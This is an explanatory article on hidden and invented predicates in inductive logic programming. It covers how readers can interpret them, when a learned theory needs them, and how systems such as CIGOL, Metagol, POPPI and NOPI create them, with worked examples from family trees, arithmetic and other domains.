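# Hidden predicates in learned rules: when a theory uses terms its readers do not have, and how to make it readable

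## What a hidden predicate is and why it makes rules hard to read

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning in which a program learns logical rules from examples. Unlike the numerical weights of a neural network, these rules are statements that a person can, in principle, read and dispute. Researchers have therefore used ILP in scientific work, for example to find rules that relate a drug's structure to its activity. But some ILP systems make their rules harder to read by adding a term of their own, with a label such as "inv" or "p1", that appears in neither the examples nor the background knowledge that people supplied. Such a term is a hidden predicate, and rules that contain one may predict new cases well without anyone being able to explain what the rules mean.

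### Predicates, rules and the learning task

A predicate is a symbol for a property or a relation. In father(X,Y), for instance, father is the predicate, and the expression holds whenever X is the father of Y. Capital letters are variables. Lower-case words in the same places name particular individuals, so father(john,harry) is a plain fact about two people. A rule, or clause, has a head and a body with the sign ":-" between them:

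```
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule means that A is a grandparent of B if A is the father of someone, C, and C is the mother of B. Two rules with the same head give two separate ways for the head to hold. ILP also usually works under the closed world assumption, which treats anything that can't be derived as false, so a reader can take the rules for a predicate to cover all the cases in which it holds.

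*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) defines the learning task using three sets. The background knowledge B contains what the learner may assume, E+ contains positive examples of the relation to learn, and E− contains negative examples. The learner must find a theory H, a set of rules, such that H together with B entails every example in E+ and none in E−. When the data contain errors, most systems instead look for a theory that gets as many examples right as possible.

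For example, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, uses a family tree whose background knowledge consists entirely of facts about fathers and mothers: john is the father of harry, harry is the father of sam, jake is the father of alice, alice is the mother of ted, and so on. Suppose the learner receives grandparent(john,sam) and grandparent(jake,ted) as positive examples and grandparent(john,harry) as a negative one. Its observed vocabulary, meaning the predicates in the examples and the background knowledge, is then father, mother and grandparent.

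### The grandparent theory

With those three predicates and no others, the learner needs four rules:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), father(C,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).
```

A learner that can add predicates may instead return this:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,B).
inv(A,B) :- father(A,B).
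inv(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

Both theories pick out the same grandparents. By Cropper and Dumančić's count, the longer one has twelve literals and the shorter one has seven, where a literal is one predicate with its arguments. The saving grows quickly with the length of the family chain. For great-grandparent, a theory in terms of father and mother needs eight rules and 32 literals, while a theory with the extra predicate still needs only three rules and eight literals, because the only change is one more step in the top rule.

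Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, who use the same example, give a purely mechanical test for such a predicate. Write ps(P) for the set of predicate symbols in a program P. Then H contains an invented symbol exactly when

ps(H) \ ps(B ∪ E+ ∪ E−) ≠ ∅,

that is, when something is left over after one strikes out of H every predicate that occurs in the background knowledge or the examples. In the theory above one strikes out grandparent, mother and father, and inv remains. Muggleton and colleagues define the matter a little differently: a predicate is an invention if the theory defines it and the background knowledge does not. On a literal reading that would make grandparent an invention too, since the learner writes rules for grandparent as well. The test that also looks at the examples is therefore the better one for finding the words that a reader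 will miss.

The test does not require the leftover symbol to have rules of its own. A hidden predicate is any predicate in the theory that is outside the observed vocabulary. An invented predicate is a hidden predicate that the learner introduces together with rules defining it, such as inv.

The theories with and without inv predict equally well. The idea that readability should also count owes much to the AI researcher Donald Michie, who in the 1980s defined machine learning in terms of both predictive accuracy and comprehensibility. Muggleton and colleagues report the three criteria he published in 1988. A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also provide its hypotheses in symbolic form. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach the hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone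 who has studied only the training data. Only the ultra-strong criterion tests whether a person understands the theory. The theory with inv meets the strong criterion even if nobody understands it, and would still meet it with fifty more predicates like inv.

### How a reader gets from inv to parent

A reader of the grandparent theory can start from the definition of inv. The predicate holds between A and B if A is the mother of B, it also holds if A is the father of B, and by the closed world assumption it holds in no other case. English has a word for exactly that. Or the reader can start from the way the top rule uses inv, and ask which relation, taken twice in succession, leads from a grandparent to a grandchild. The answer is again "parent". It then remains to write parent for inv everywhere and see whether the result is true:

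```
grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).
parent(A,B) :- father(A,B).
parent(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

It is, and the change of label has altered no prediction.

Readers can easily work out what inv means because everything around it has a familiar name, but those names are easy to remove. In the family programs that Muggleton and colleagues wrote for tests with readers, the relation to learn is called p, so readers can't work back from the word "grandparent". In one version they also replaced father and mother with q1 and q2, and the people's names with two-letter strings. A reader of that version learns little more than that p1 holds wherever q1 or q2 holds.

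The reader also cannot recover the missing words from the form of the rules. Muggleton and colleagues also invented a chemistry example in which q1 and q2 are two reactions between substances, and four rules define exothermic(X,Y) in the same way that the four rules above define grandparent. A helper predicate that covered both reactions would have the same two-line definition as inv, but it would mean something like "yields, by one reaction or the other", not "parent". In the family example, readers can work out what inv means mainly because they know what father and mother mean.

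### A harder case

Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, discuss a less convenient example. It comes from work on probabilistic rules, and the relation to predict is which professor advises which student. The number after each head is the probability with which the rule applies when its body holds:

```
advised_by(A,B) : 0.3 :- professor(B), student(A),
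                         project(C,A), project(C,B), r_1_1(A,B,C).
advised_by(A,B) : 0.6 :- professor(B), student(A),
                         ta(C,A), taughtby(C,B).
r_1_1(A,B,C) : 0.2 :- publication(P,B,C), publication(P,A,C).
```

Here project(C,A) means that A has worked on project C, and publication(P,A,C) means that A is an author of publication P, which came out of project C. The rule about teaching assistants is easy to follow: a professor may well advise a student who assists on the professor's course. The rule about projects contains r_1_1, whose name only identifies it as the first hidden condition of the first rule.

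Gentili and colleagues suggest the name "collaboretedOn" (their spelling). With that name, the rule means that B may be the adviser of A if both have worked on project C and have collaborated on it. This is a sensible guess, but the name is too broad. It makes the last condition look almost redundant, because the rule already requires both people to have worked on the project. The definition actually requires a joint publication from the project.

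"Co-authored" does not fit either, because r_1_1 holds with a probability of only 0.2 for a pair with one joint paper, even though they certainly co-authored it. In programs of this type each further paper is another independent chance, so with five joint papers the probability is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. For a pair with one shared project, the contribution of the project rule therefore rises from 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 with one joint paper to about 0.20 with five. The predicate r_1_1 seems to express how strongly joint papers count as evidence that one author advises the other. Readers can understand this once it is explained, but English has no ordinary word for it.

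This example has one hidden predicate in a theory of three rules. Gentili and colleagues point out that theories with many rules are the hardest to read, and that renaming the predicates by hand usually takes a domain expert. They add that the lack of meaningful names also makes it harder for programmers to debug the theory or reuse part of it.

### No name, no concept, no definition

A hidden predicate causes at least three problems for readers, including its lack of a name. Fixing one may do nothing for the others.

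The only thing inv lacks is a meaningful name, because its definition is given and the reader already knows the concept. The remedy is to choose the right name or to remove inv by unfolding, which means replacing a predicate in a rule's body with the bodies of the rules that define it. Unfolding inv gives back the four-rule theory.

A predicate may also match no concept that the reader has. Suppose that a learner working on the same family tree had come up with this:

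```
h(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
h(A,B) :- father(B,A).
```

So h(A,B) holds if A is the mother of B, or if B is the father of A. The definition is complete and as short as that of inv, and every word in it is familiar. Anyone can check that h holds between matilda and her daughter alice, and between alice and her father jake. But nobody groups these two relations together, so no existing word fits h. If the predicate is worth keeping, somebody has to coin a term and teach it to the theory's readers. It is debatable whether an existing word fits r_1_1 or whether it also needs a new one.

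The remaining obstacle is that some hidden predicates have no written definition. These are called latent predicates, and they are defined only by a cluster, a matrix or a neural classifier, not by rules. *Theory reconstruction* (2016) mentions two early methods based on clustering. Popescul and Ungar (2004) clustered the objects of each type and made each cluster a predicate, while Kok and Domingos (2007) clustered both predicates and individuals. If such a method put john, liz and sam into one cluster, the new predicate would be true of all three, but the reader would have only a list of members and no explanation of what they have in common.

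A matrix can play the same part. Gentili and colleagues describe a method by Sato and others that starts from two known relations, such as the genre and the language of a film, and looks for a third relation to link them:

language(X,Z) ⇔ ∃Y: genre(X,Y) ∧ r2_abd(Y,Z)

The method writes each relation as a table of numbers with a 1 wherever the relation holds. If R₁ is the table of films and genres and R₃ the table of films and languages, it solves R₃ = min₁(R₁R₂) for the unknown table R₂, where min₁ reduces every entry greater than 1 to 1. The resulting table of genres and languages is the entire definition of r2_abd. Gentili and colleagues suggest the name "genre_lang", but say that the user has to supply both the name and the interpretation. Their suggested name tells the reader which two kinds of thing the relation connects, but not how they are connected, and a better name probably wouldn't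 help while nobody knows what the relation means. Interpreting a latent predicate has to start with finding out which cases it covers and whether any formula in the observed vocabulary covers the same ones.

### Public and private names

Whether a name helps also depends on who is reading. Muggleton and colleagues call a predicate symbol public with respect to a population of people if it is part of the background knowledge of every person in that population, and private otherwise. The symbol father is public for almost any group of adults who read English, while p1 is private for all such groups. Technical terms fall in between. For example, one of the rules about chemical rings that Gentili and colleagues took from a standard data set defines the predicate anthracene, the name of a compound. That symbol is public for a group of organic chemists, but it becomes private if someone who has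 never heard of anthracene joins the group. The definition is rather strict, but it shows that a correct, established name can still be of no use to the people reading the theory.

A predicate can be observed or hidden regardless of whether its name is public or private, because the first depends on what the learner received and the second on what the readers know. In the programs with q1 and q2 in place of father and mother, both predicates are observed, since the facts about the family use them, but their names are private. If somebody renames inv as parent, its name becomes public, but the predicate is still hidden by the test of Cropper and Morel, because parent occurs in neither the examples nor the background knowledge.

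Muggleton and colleagues suppose that people understand a private symbol by matching it to a public one they already have. This describes inv fairly well, but h has no public symbol to match, and the nearest public names for r_1_1 are only approximate. A reader who accepts "collaborated on" for r_1_1 without looking at the definition will expect the project rule to cover pairs who worked closely together but never published anything.

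## Deciding whether the theory needs a new predicate

Before looking for a name for a hidden predicate, a reader can first check whether the theory needs it. Sometimes a learner adds a predicate because no finite set of rules in the observed vocabulary covers the data. More often such a set exists, and the new predicate only makes it shorter. The predicate inv only shortens the grandparent theory, so a reader who dislikes it can ask for the four rules about fathers and mothers instead. If no finite theory exists without the predicate, the reader has to learn what it means.

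Flener and Yılmaz, in *Inductive Synthesis of Recursive Logic Programs* (1999), call an invention necessary if the learner's restrictions allow no adequate finite theory that uses only observed predicates. Otherwise, they call it useful if the new predicate is recursive, meaning that it appears in the body of one of its own rules, and pragmatic if it isn't, as with inv. They call recursive inventions useful because recursion can make a theory much faster to run. Their example is a program that sorts a list by inserting one element at a time. If the background knowledge contains permutation and ordered, the learner could define insert without recursion, as "any rearrangement of the list and the new element that is in order". But the number of rearrangements grows as n!, which exceeds three million for ten elements, while a recursive insert takes about n steps.

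### Multiplication without addition

The standard example of a necessary predicate comes from arithmetic. In it, 0 is zero and s(X) is the number after X, so 2 is s(s(0)). The positive examples are every true fact of the form multiply(X,Y,Z), where Z is X times Y. Stahl, in *On the Utility of Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming* (1994), takes the case from a 1991 report by C. X. Ling on what he called necessary theoretical terms. She states that no theory using only multiply, s and 0 solves the task, but that one with an extra predicate for addition does.

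It is easy to see where the difficulty lies. A rule can add a fixed number by writing that many copies of s, so the two times table needs no new predicate:

```
multiply(s(s(0)),0,0).
multiply(s(s(0)),s(X),s(s(Z))) :- multiply(s(s(0)),X,Z).
```

The three times table works in the same way with three copies of s. But the general step from X times Y to X + 1 times Y adds Y, which can be any number, and no rule can contain a variable number of copies of s. With add, four rules are enough:

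```
add(0,Y,Y).
add(s(X),Y,s(Z)) :- add(X,Y,Z).
multiply(0,Y,0).
multiply(s(X),Y,Z) :- multiply(X,Y,W), add(Y,W,Z).
```

To work out 2 times 2, with ordinary numerals for short:

1. By the last rule, multiply(2,2,Z) requires multiply(1,2,W) and add(2,W,Z).
2. By the same rule, multiply(1,2,W) requires multiply(0,2,V) and add(2,V,W).
3. The third rule gives V = 0.
4. The rules for add give add(0,0,0), then add(1,0,1), then add(2,0,2), so W = 2.
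5. They also give add(0,2,2), then add(1,2,3), then add(2,2,4), so Z = 4.

Unfolding cannot remove add from this theory. The second rule for add has add in its body, so each replacement leaves another add to replace. Every necessary predicate must be recursive, at least when nothing limits the length of the rules, because unfolding can remove any non-recursive predicate and leave a finite theory. But a recursive predicate may be unnecessary, as insert shows, so a reader who finds recursion in a hidden predicate's definition still has to check whether the theory needs it.

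### What logic guarantees and what it leaves undecidable

Adding predicates works for far more than multiplication. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1952 that any recursively enumerable set of formulas in first-order logic has a finite axiomatisation if the axioms may use additional predicates. A set is recursively enumerable if a computer program can list its members, even if the list never ends. A finite axiomatisation is a finite set of statements that implies exactly those formulas, apart from formulas that contain the added predicates. Flener and Yılmaz add the condition that the set must already contain everything that follows from its members.

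Zach's short note on Kleene's paper, also titled *Finite Axiomatizability of Theories in the Predicate Calculus Using Additional Predicate Symbols*, adds that if the language includes identity, the theory must have only infinite models. His example is Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the natural numbers. No finite set of axioms in the same vocabulary can replace its infinitely many axioms, but a finite set with extra predicates can.

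Zach also outlines the proof. The new predicates first describe a weak arithmetic in which every formula has a code number, then pick out the codes of the true formulas and of the theory's axioms. It then suffices to state that all the axioms are true.

Kleene's result is little help to someone who wants a readable theory. Predicates about the code numbers of formulas are much harder to understand than `add`, and Kleene's construction introduces them whether or not the theory needs them. Stahl, in *Predicate Invention in ILP* (1993), also objects to these needless predicates and adds that the proof gives no practical way to build a theory. Kleene's result also concerns full first-order logic, whereas ILP systems restrict the form of their rules, including the rules for any predicate they add.

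A learner that invents predicates only when necessary must detect when the observed vocabulary is insufficient. Stahl proved that no general method can do this, because it is undecidable whether a recursively enumerable set of facts has a finite axiomatisation in a given vocabulary. The result follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its output has a given property, unless all possible outputs have the property or none do. Here the output is the list of facts, and the property is having a finite axiomatisation. Even a learner given the program that generates the facts could not always tell whether it needed a new predicate. A learner with a finite set of possible theories can tell, because it can test them all.

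Both results concern complete and possibly infinite sets of facts, for a simple reason. With finitely many examples a new predicate is never strictly necessary, because the learner can return the positive examples themselves as its theory:

```
grandparent(john,sam).
grandparent(jake,ted).
```

This theory entails every positive example and no negative one, so it satisfies the definition of the learning task, but it makes no predictions about anyone outside the examples. To exclude such theories, Stahl assumes a safeguard such as cross-validation, which tests a theory on examples held back from training. She admits that this isn't fully satisfactory. Whether a predicate is necessary therefore depends on which cases beyond the examples the theory has to cover.

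### Where a new predicate can help

Stahl then asked a narrower question, which does have answers. If a learner may only use rules of a certain form, can new predicates defined by rules of that form ever let it solve a task it otherwise could not? She counts invention as useful in a rule language if there is at least one such task, and useless if there is none.

| Rule language | Can a new predicate help? | Example |
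|---|---|---|
| Rules with function symbols such as s, otherwise almost unrestricted | Yes | Multiplication needs add |
| Rules that must fit a template or stay under a size limit | Yes | A helper predicate splits one long rule into two short ones |
| Rules with function symbols in which the body has no variables of its own | Yes | Reversing a list needs a helper with a third argument for the part already reversed |
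| Rules without function symbols in which the body has no variables of its own | No | Grandparent remains out of reach given only parent |
| Rules without function symbols that use only properties, not relations | No | A condition about some other person C cannot connect C to A |
| All rules without function symbols | No | For a fixed set of people, ordinary rules can replace a recursive predicate |

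Templates are worth a closer look, because they can produce hidden predicates that have little to do with the subject. Suppose that the background knowledge contains parent, and that every rule must have the form P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B). Great-grandparent takes three steps and the template allows only two, so the learner has to write:

```
great_grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), new(C,B).
new(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).
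```

Here `new` means grandparent, but the learner added it only because the template was too short. With a longer template, it could have written a single rule without inventing a predicate. Stahl's own example is similar, with a template that allows two conditions and a target that needs three. She notes that unfolding can remove most such predicates. Readers who find one should therefore check the learner's settings before looking for a concept behind it. Inventing predicates also does not overcome every limit. Stahl gives a rule that computes a value from two intermediate values, and no set of rules whose conditions each take only one value as input can replace it.

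The grandparent example in the table shows how inventing a predicate can fail completely. If a rule for grandparent(A,B) may mention only A and B, it cannot refer to the person between them. Adding new(A,B) to the body does not help, because the rules for new may also mention only A and B. The learner can at best write a separate rule for each person in the middle, such as one for john's grandchildren through harry.

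### Rules for people the learner has never met

The theorem in the last row of the table is less damaging than it looks, because it assumes a fixed, finite set of individuals. It looks the most damaging because many data sets consist of plain facts about named individuals, without function symbols. In a fixed set of twenty people, a line of descent has at most nineteen steps, so nineteen rules can cover every possible ancestor: one for parents, one for grandparents and so on. Stahl's proof relies on the same kind of limit, since only rules with up to a certain number of variables matter, and that number depends partly on how many individuals there are.

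Stahl saw that this limit disappears if the rules are also meant for new people. Her example is the relation male_ancestor, with parent and male as background knowledge. She suggests that for arbitrary people only a new recursive predicate such as ancestor might help. But that example does not work, because male_ancestor can be recursive itself:

```
male_ancestor(A,B) :- male(A), parent(A,B).
male_ancestor(A,B) :- male_ancestor(A,C), parent(C,B).
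```

The first rule checks that A is male, and the second extends the line of descent by one generation without changing A. The theory is correct for families of any size and contains no hidden predicate.

Her general point survives with a slightly different relation. Let royal_ancestor(A,B) hold if A is an ancestor of B and both are monarchs, with parent and monarch as background knowledge. The people between A and B may all be commoners, and royal_ancestor never holds of a commoner, so the learner can't use it to move down the family tree one generation at a time. Without a new predicate it needs a separate rule for each number of generations between the two monarchs, and for arbitrary families there is no largest number. With ancestor, three rules suffice:

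```
royal_ancestor(A,B) :- monarch(A), monarch(B), ancestor(A,B).
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,B).
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,C), ancestor(C,B).
```

So the theorem about rules without function symbols matters little to anyone who wants to apply a theory to new cases, but the other two negative results still matter. When a rule may mention only the variables A and B, the learner can't describe a grandparent however many people the data includes, because it needs a third variable. When the vocabulary contains only properties, adding people doesn't help either, since the learner can't distinguish people with the same observed properties unless a rule names them. In both languages, a user whose learner fails should relax the restriction on the rules or supply relations, rather than wait for a better predicate.

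### Signs that a learner needs a new predicate

Since no general test exists, learners rely on rough signs. The most direct is a failed search. CHAMP, a system described by Kijsirikul, Numao and Shimura (1992), in *Discrimination-Based Constructive Induction*, first tries to build rules from the given predicates and invents one only if that fails. Asked to learn how to reverse a list, it produced this rule, in which concat puts the element X at the end of the list V:

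```
reverse([X|Y],Z) :- reverse(Y,V), concat(X,V,Z).
```

But a failed search shows only that that search did not find a theory. Kijsirikul and colleagues report that another learner, FOIL, learned reverse without concat by using a background predicate, components, that splits a list into its first element and the rest. FOIL produced a single rule with ten variables and seven conditions, of which four split a list and three call reverse again on a shorter one.

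The predicate concat was therefore not necessary, though few readers would prefer the version without it.

Other learners use the size of the theory as the test. Ling's system MENDEL treats the vocabulary as insufficient once the theory grows past a fixed bound. This can easily give a false positive, since a theory of great-grandparent is long but can be written using only father and mother. As a partial safeguard, MENDEL keeps a new predicate only if further learning produces a directly recursive rule for it. That would exclude inv, but not an unnecessary recursive predicate such as concat.

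CHAMP uses a bound that depends on the data. If a rule isn't reasonably accurate, CHAMP rejects it when writing it down takes more bits than listing the positive examples it covers. For p positive and n negative examples, the cost of the list is

log₂(p + n) + log₂ C(p + n, p),

where C(p + n, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the examples are positive. With eight positive examples out of sixteen this comes to about 18 bits, and with a hundred out of two hundred to about 203. The same inaccurate rule may therefore count as too long in a small data set and acceptable in a larger one, although the concept to learn has not changed.

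If the training families in the monarch example are small, the search can succeed and the theory can stay small even though the theory needs ancestor. When no two related monarchs in the data have more than two commoners between them, three short rules cover every example, but those rules fail on families with a longer gap. A user can check for this problem by testing the theory on larger families than those in the training data.

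Unexplained exceptions to a rule are another sign that the theory needs a new predicate. As Stahl describes it, the system MOBAL lists the cases in which each rule has given a wrong answer. If a known predicate separates these exceptions from the cases where the rule works, MOBAL adds it to the rule as a condition. If none does, MOBAL invents a predicate and tries to learn a definition. It keeps the new predicate only if it finds at least two rules that define the predicate and enough uses for it in other rules. Without such a check, a few recording errors could look like a new concept. The method can't detect rules that are too narrow. The three rules about monarchs, for example, miss some positive answers but give no wrong ones, so they would never produce an exception for MOBAL to list.

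Exceptions can also show that the data lack information that no definition can supply. When Kijsirikul and colleagues had CHAMP learn "grandmother" from facts about parents, the obvious rule also covered every grandfather. CHAMP added a condition, labeled "female" in the paper, but facts about who is whose parent don't reveal anyone's sex, so it could define the condition only by listing the women it had identified from the examples. The list raised accuracy on test cases from 98.6% to 99.7%, and the remaining errors came from women not on it.

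Athakravi, Broda and Russo (2012), in *Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming*, give a smaller case of the same problem. The learner is given the same facts about two birds, alex and bob, except that alex can fly and bob can't. It can only invent a predicate p, declare that p holds of alex, and conclude that whatever has p can fly. In a second version, the background knowledge also includes the fact that alex is a pigeon, and the learner may use pigeon as a condition. It then finds the rule that pigeons fly, without inventing a predicate.

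## How learners invent predicates

A learner that adds a predicate has to decide how many arguments it takes, which rules use it and which rules define it. It can't get these answers directly from the examples, because the new predicate doesn't appear in them. In inverse resolution, the learner looks for repetition in its existing rules. With metarules, it fills in user-written templates. In learning from failures, it proposes whole theories and uses each failure to rule out others. The method affects what kind of definition readers have to interpret.

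### Inverse resolution

Each step of unfolding is a step of resolution, the standard form of inference in logic programming. Inverse resolution runs these steps backwards. The learner looks for a predicate that would give its current rules when unfolded. Muggleton and Buntine (1988), in *Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution*, used this idea in a system called CIGOL ("logic" spelled backwards).

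Two of the four grandparent rules are enough to show how it works:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).
```

1. The learner keeps what the two rules share, which is grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C).
2. It adds a new predicate, n1, in place of the parts that differ, father(C,B) and mother(C,B).
3. As arguments, n1 gets the variables that occur both in the shared part and in the differing parts. These are C and B.
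4. Each differing part becomes the body of a rule for n1.

```
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), n1(C,B).
n1(C,B) :- father(C,B).
n1(C,B) :- mother(C,B).
```

The other two grandparent rules, which begin with mother(A,C), can also use n1. That leaves two rules that differ only in whether A is a father or a mother, so the learner can repeat the procedure. The second invented predicate has the same definition as n1, and merging the two gives the familiar theory with inv.

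The first step lengthens the four rules from 12 literals to 13, and only reusing n1 shortens the theory, to 10 literals and then to 7. In her 1993 overview, Stahl reports that CIGOL and its successor LFP2 apply the operation where it shrinks the knowledge base. A learner that applied this test by counting literals and looking only one step ahead would never start on the grandparent rules.

CIGOL itself could not take the step above, because it defines a new predicate only by facts without conditions. The rules it starts from may differ in their terms but not in their predicates. Suppose that generation(A,N) gives the number of A's generation in the family, and that the learner has these rules:

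```
elder(A,B) :- generation(A,N), generation(B,s(N)).
elder(A,B) :- generation(A,N), generation(B,s(s(N))).
elder(A,B) :- generation(A,N), generation(B,s(s(s(N)))).
```

CIGOL's version of the operation gives:

```
elder(A,B) :- generation(A,N), generation(B,s(M)), n2(N,M).
n2(N,N).
n2(N,s(N)).
n2(N,s(s(N))).
```

This reduces the number of literals from nine to seven. With only two of the three rules, the number would not fall. CIGOL chooses N and M as arguments because their values depend on each other in every rule, while A and B vary freely.

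A reader can work out that n2(N,M) holds if M is equal to N or greater by one or two. But CIGOL may then generalise the definition, for example to "M is at least N", and elder would cover any number of generations. Stahl points out that the operation alone leaves a theory's predictions unchanged, but later generalisation can make the theory less accurate. As a safeguard, the user acts as a teacher, answering questions about each generalisation and supplying names. The user also has to provide the initial set of rules.

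### Metarules

Nobody showed that these early operations would find a suitable theory whenever one exists, as Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2015) point out in *Meta-interpretive learning of higher-order dyadic datalog*. They attribute this partly to the lack of any advance limit on which theories the search should consider. Their own system, Metagol, gets such a limit from metarules, which are rule templates with variables in place of the predicates:

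```
P(A,B) :- Q(A,B).
P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).
```

Metagol tries to prove the positive examples. When a proof needs a rule that does not exist yet, it fills in a template and keeps the result. It first looks for a theory of one rule, then of two, and so on, allowing up to i − 1 new predicate symbols in a theory of i rules.

Suppose that the learner has one positive example for each route from grandparent to grandchild: john and sam, jake and ted, matilda and ted, and alice and bob, whose father is alice's son ted. Suppose also that there are enough negative examples to exclude wrong theories. The search then goes as follows:

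1. No theory of one or two rules covers all four routes, so Metagol allows three rules and two new symbols, p1 and p2.
2. To prove grandparent(john,sam), it eventually tries the longer template with grandparent for P and p1 for both Q and R.
3. It now has to get from john to sam in two steps of p1, which has no rules yet. It fills in the shorter template to get p1(A,B) :- father(A,B). John is the father of harry and harry is the father of sam, so the proof succeeds.
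4. For jake and ted, the same rules lead from jake to alice but no further, because alice is ted's mother. Metagol adds p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
5. The other two examples follow from these three rules, and p2 remains unused.

With only the first two examples, Metagol would have stopped at two plain rules about fathers and mothers, so whether readers encounter p1 depends on the data. The predicate has two arguments because the templates do, so the user sets that number by choosing the templates, perhaps without thinking about it. Muggleton and colleagues also limit rules to two conditions, which they note forces the learner to invent more predicates and gives it more opportunities to reuse them.

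Some of the predicates that Metagol invents are easy to recognise. From a predicate succ(M,N), which means that N is the number after M, it learned this theory of even numbers:

```
even(0).
even(N) :- even_1(N,M), even_2(M).
even_1(N,M) :- succ(M,N).
even_2(N) :- even_1(N,M), even(M).
```

Here even_2 means "odd", a concept any reader has. even_1 means "the number before", and Metagol needed it only because its search must count downwards to guarantee that it ends, while succ counts upwards.

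Other inventions match no ordinary concept. In a well-known puzzle, the learner has to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones by their carriages. Metagol found a theory that is right about all twenty trains and equivalent to the winning entry in a competition:

```
east(T) :- t1(T), t2(T).
t1(T) :- car(T,C), closed(C).
t1(T) :- cdr(T,R), load1_triangle(R).
t2(T) :- car(T,C), short(C).
t2(T) :- cdr(T,R), east(R).
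```

In these rules, car refers to the first carriage and cdr to the rest of the train. The predicate t1 holds if the first carriage is closed or a carriage behind it carries a triangle. The predicate t2 holds if the first carriage is short or the rest of the train would count as eastbound on its own. Both definitions are short and complete, but neither predicate has an obvious name.

The labels can also change meaning as more data come in. When Metagol learned to build a stable wall from eight examples, buildWall_1 meant "fetch a brick and put it on top". With ten examples it found a different theory, in which buildWall_2 had that meaning and buildWall_1 also required the wall to have no gap. Anyone relying on the earlier meaning of buildWall_1 would have misread the new theory.

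*Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (2026) examines how little structure such a learner needs. Its learner uses a small set of templates, with at most two conditions and three variables per rule, and reuses concepts from earlier tasks in its programs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

### Learning from failures

The main weakness of metarules is that somebody has to write them. Cropper and Morel note that if the set is too small, the learner finds no solution, whether or not it invents predicates. Their system, Popper, uses no such templates and repeats three stages. In the generate stage, a constraint solver produces a theory that satisfies all the constraints so far. In the test stage, Popper runs the theory on the examples. In the third stage, if the theory failed, Popper derives new constraints from the failure and starts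 again.

Cropper and Morel extended Popper to invent predicates and called the result POPPI. On the grandparent task it might generate this theory:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,B).
inv(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

The theory covers john and sam but misses jake and ted. Adding conditions to either rule cannot make the theory cover jake or ted, so POPPI discards every theory that only adds conditions. It keeps theories that add another rule for inv, and one of these solves the task. If a theory covers a negative example, POPPI discards more general versions of it, because they would cover that example too.

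The solver chooses how many arguments inv has, up to a maximum that the user sets, and infers their types from how the theory uses it. Some earlier systems required the user to declare both in advance, which Cropper and Morel say "rather defeats the point". POPPI users must still state which known predicates may appear in heads and bodies, and limit the number of variables, conditions and rules. If the limit is n rules, POPPI allows n − 1 new symbols.

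These limits can make an invented predicate necessary. Cropper and Morel allowed at most three rules in some of their experiments. That limit excludes the four-rule theory of grandparents, so the learner needs inv.

POPPI minimises the number of literals and Metagol minimises the number of rules, so they can return different theories. Suppose that the examples cover only three of the four routes to a grandchild. Three plain rules are then enough, with nine literals in total. The theory with inv also has three rules but only seven literals, so POPPI would return it. Metagol would return whichever of the two it found first.

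Popper is still in use. *HyDI* (2026) combines it with deep learning to classify entries in a database of chemicals. It uses a version of Popper that tolerates errors in the data and minimises description length, which balances a theory's size against its mistakes.

| Method | Who fixes the number of arguments | What the user supplies | What definition the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse resolution in CIGOL | The system, from variables whose values depend on each other | Rules to start from and answers to questions | Facts without conditions, which CIGOL may generalise later |
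| Metarules in Metagol | The user, through the templates | Templates and ordered lists of predicates and constants | Short rules, often with one invention inside another |
| Learning from failures in POPPI | The solver, up to the user's maximum | Lists of usable predicates and limits on size | Rules of any form within the limits, with as few literals as possible |

### Inventing a predicate in order to deny it

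The hidden predicates so far each describe part of the concept to learn, as inv does for grandparent. A learner that can also negate its inventions may produce one that describes the exceptions. Cerna and Cropper (2024), in *Generalisation through Negation and Predicate Invention*, give an example from Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about structures made of coloured pieces. Their system NOPI, which builds on Popper, learned this theory:

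```
f(X) :- scene(X), not inv1(X).
inv1(X) :- cone(X,C), not red(C).
```

The condition scene(X) means only that X is a structure, and "not" holds when the learner cannot derive what follows it. So inv1 means "has a cone that is not red", and f holds of every structure without such a cone, meaning that all its cones are red.

NOPI needs the extra predicate because a variable that occurs only in a rule's body means "some". The body cone(X,C), red(C) means that some cone is red, and cone(X,C), not red(C) means that some cone is not red. "Every cone is red" is the negation of the second statement, and a rule can negate that whole statement only if the statement has its own predicate. Without one, the learner has to list cases such as "exactly two red cones" or "exactly three red cones", and the list fails on a structure with four.

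Readers can easily misinterpret such a predicate. Someone who has just worked out that inv means "parent" may expect inv1 to mean roughly what f means. But if they rename inv1 to all_red, the theory holds of exactly those structures with at least one cone that is not red. A reader can also confuse "no cone is non-red" with "some cone is red". A structure with one red and one green cone satisfies only the second.

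They also differ when there are no cones at all. A structure made entirely of blue blocks has no cone that is not red, so f holds of it. The family tree offers a more striking case:

```
only_daughters(A) :- person(A), not inv(A).
inv(A) :- parent(A,B), not female(B).
```

Under these rules, every childless person counts as having only daughters. Logicians are used to this, but many other readers would not expect it from the name.

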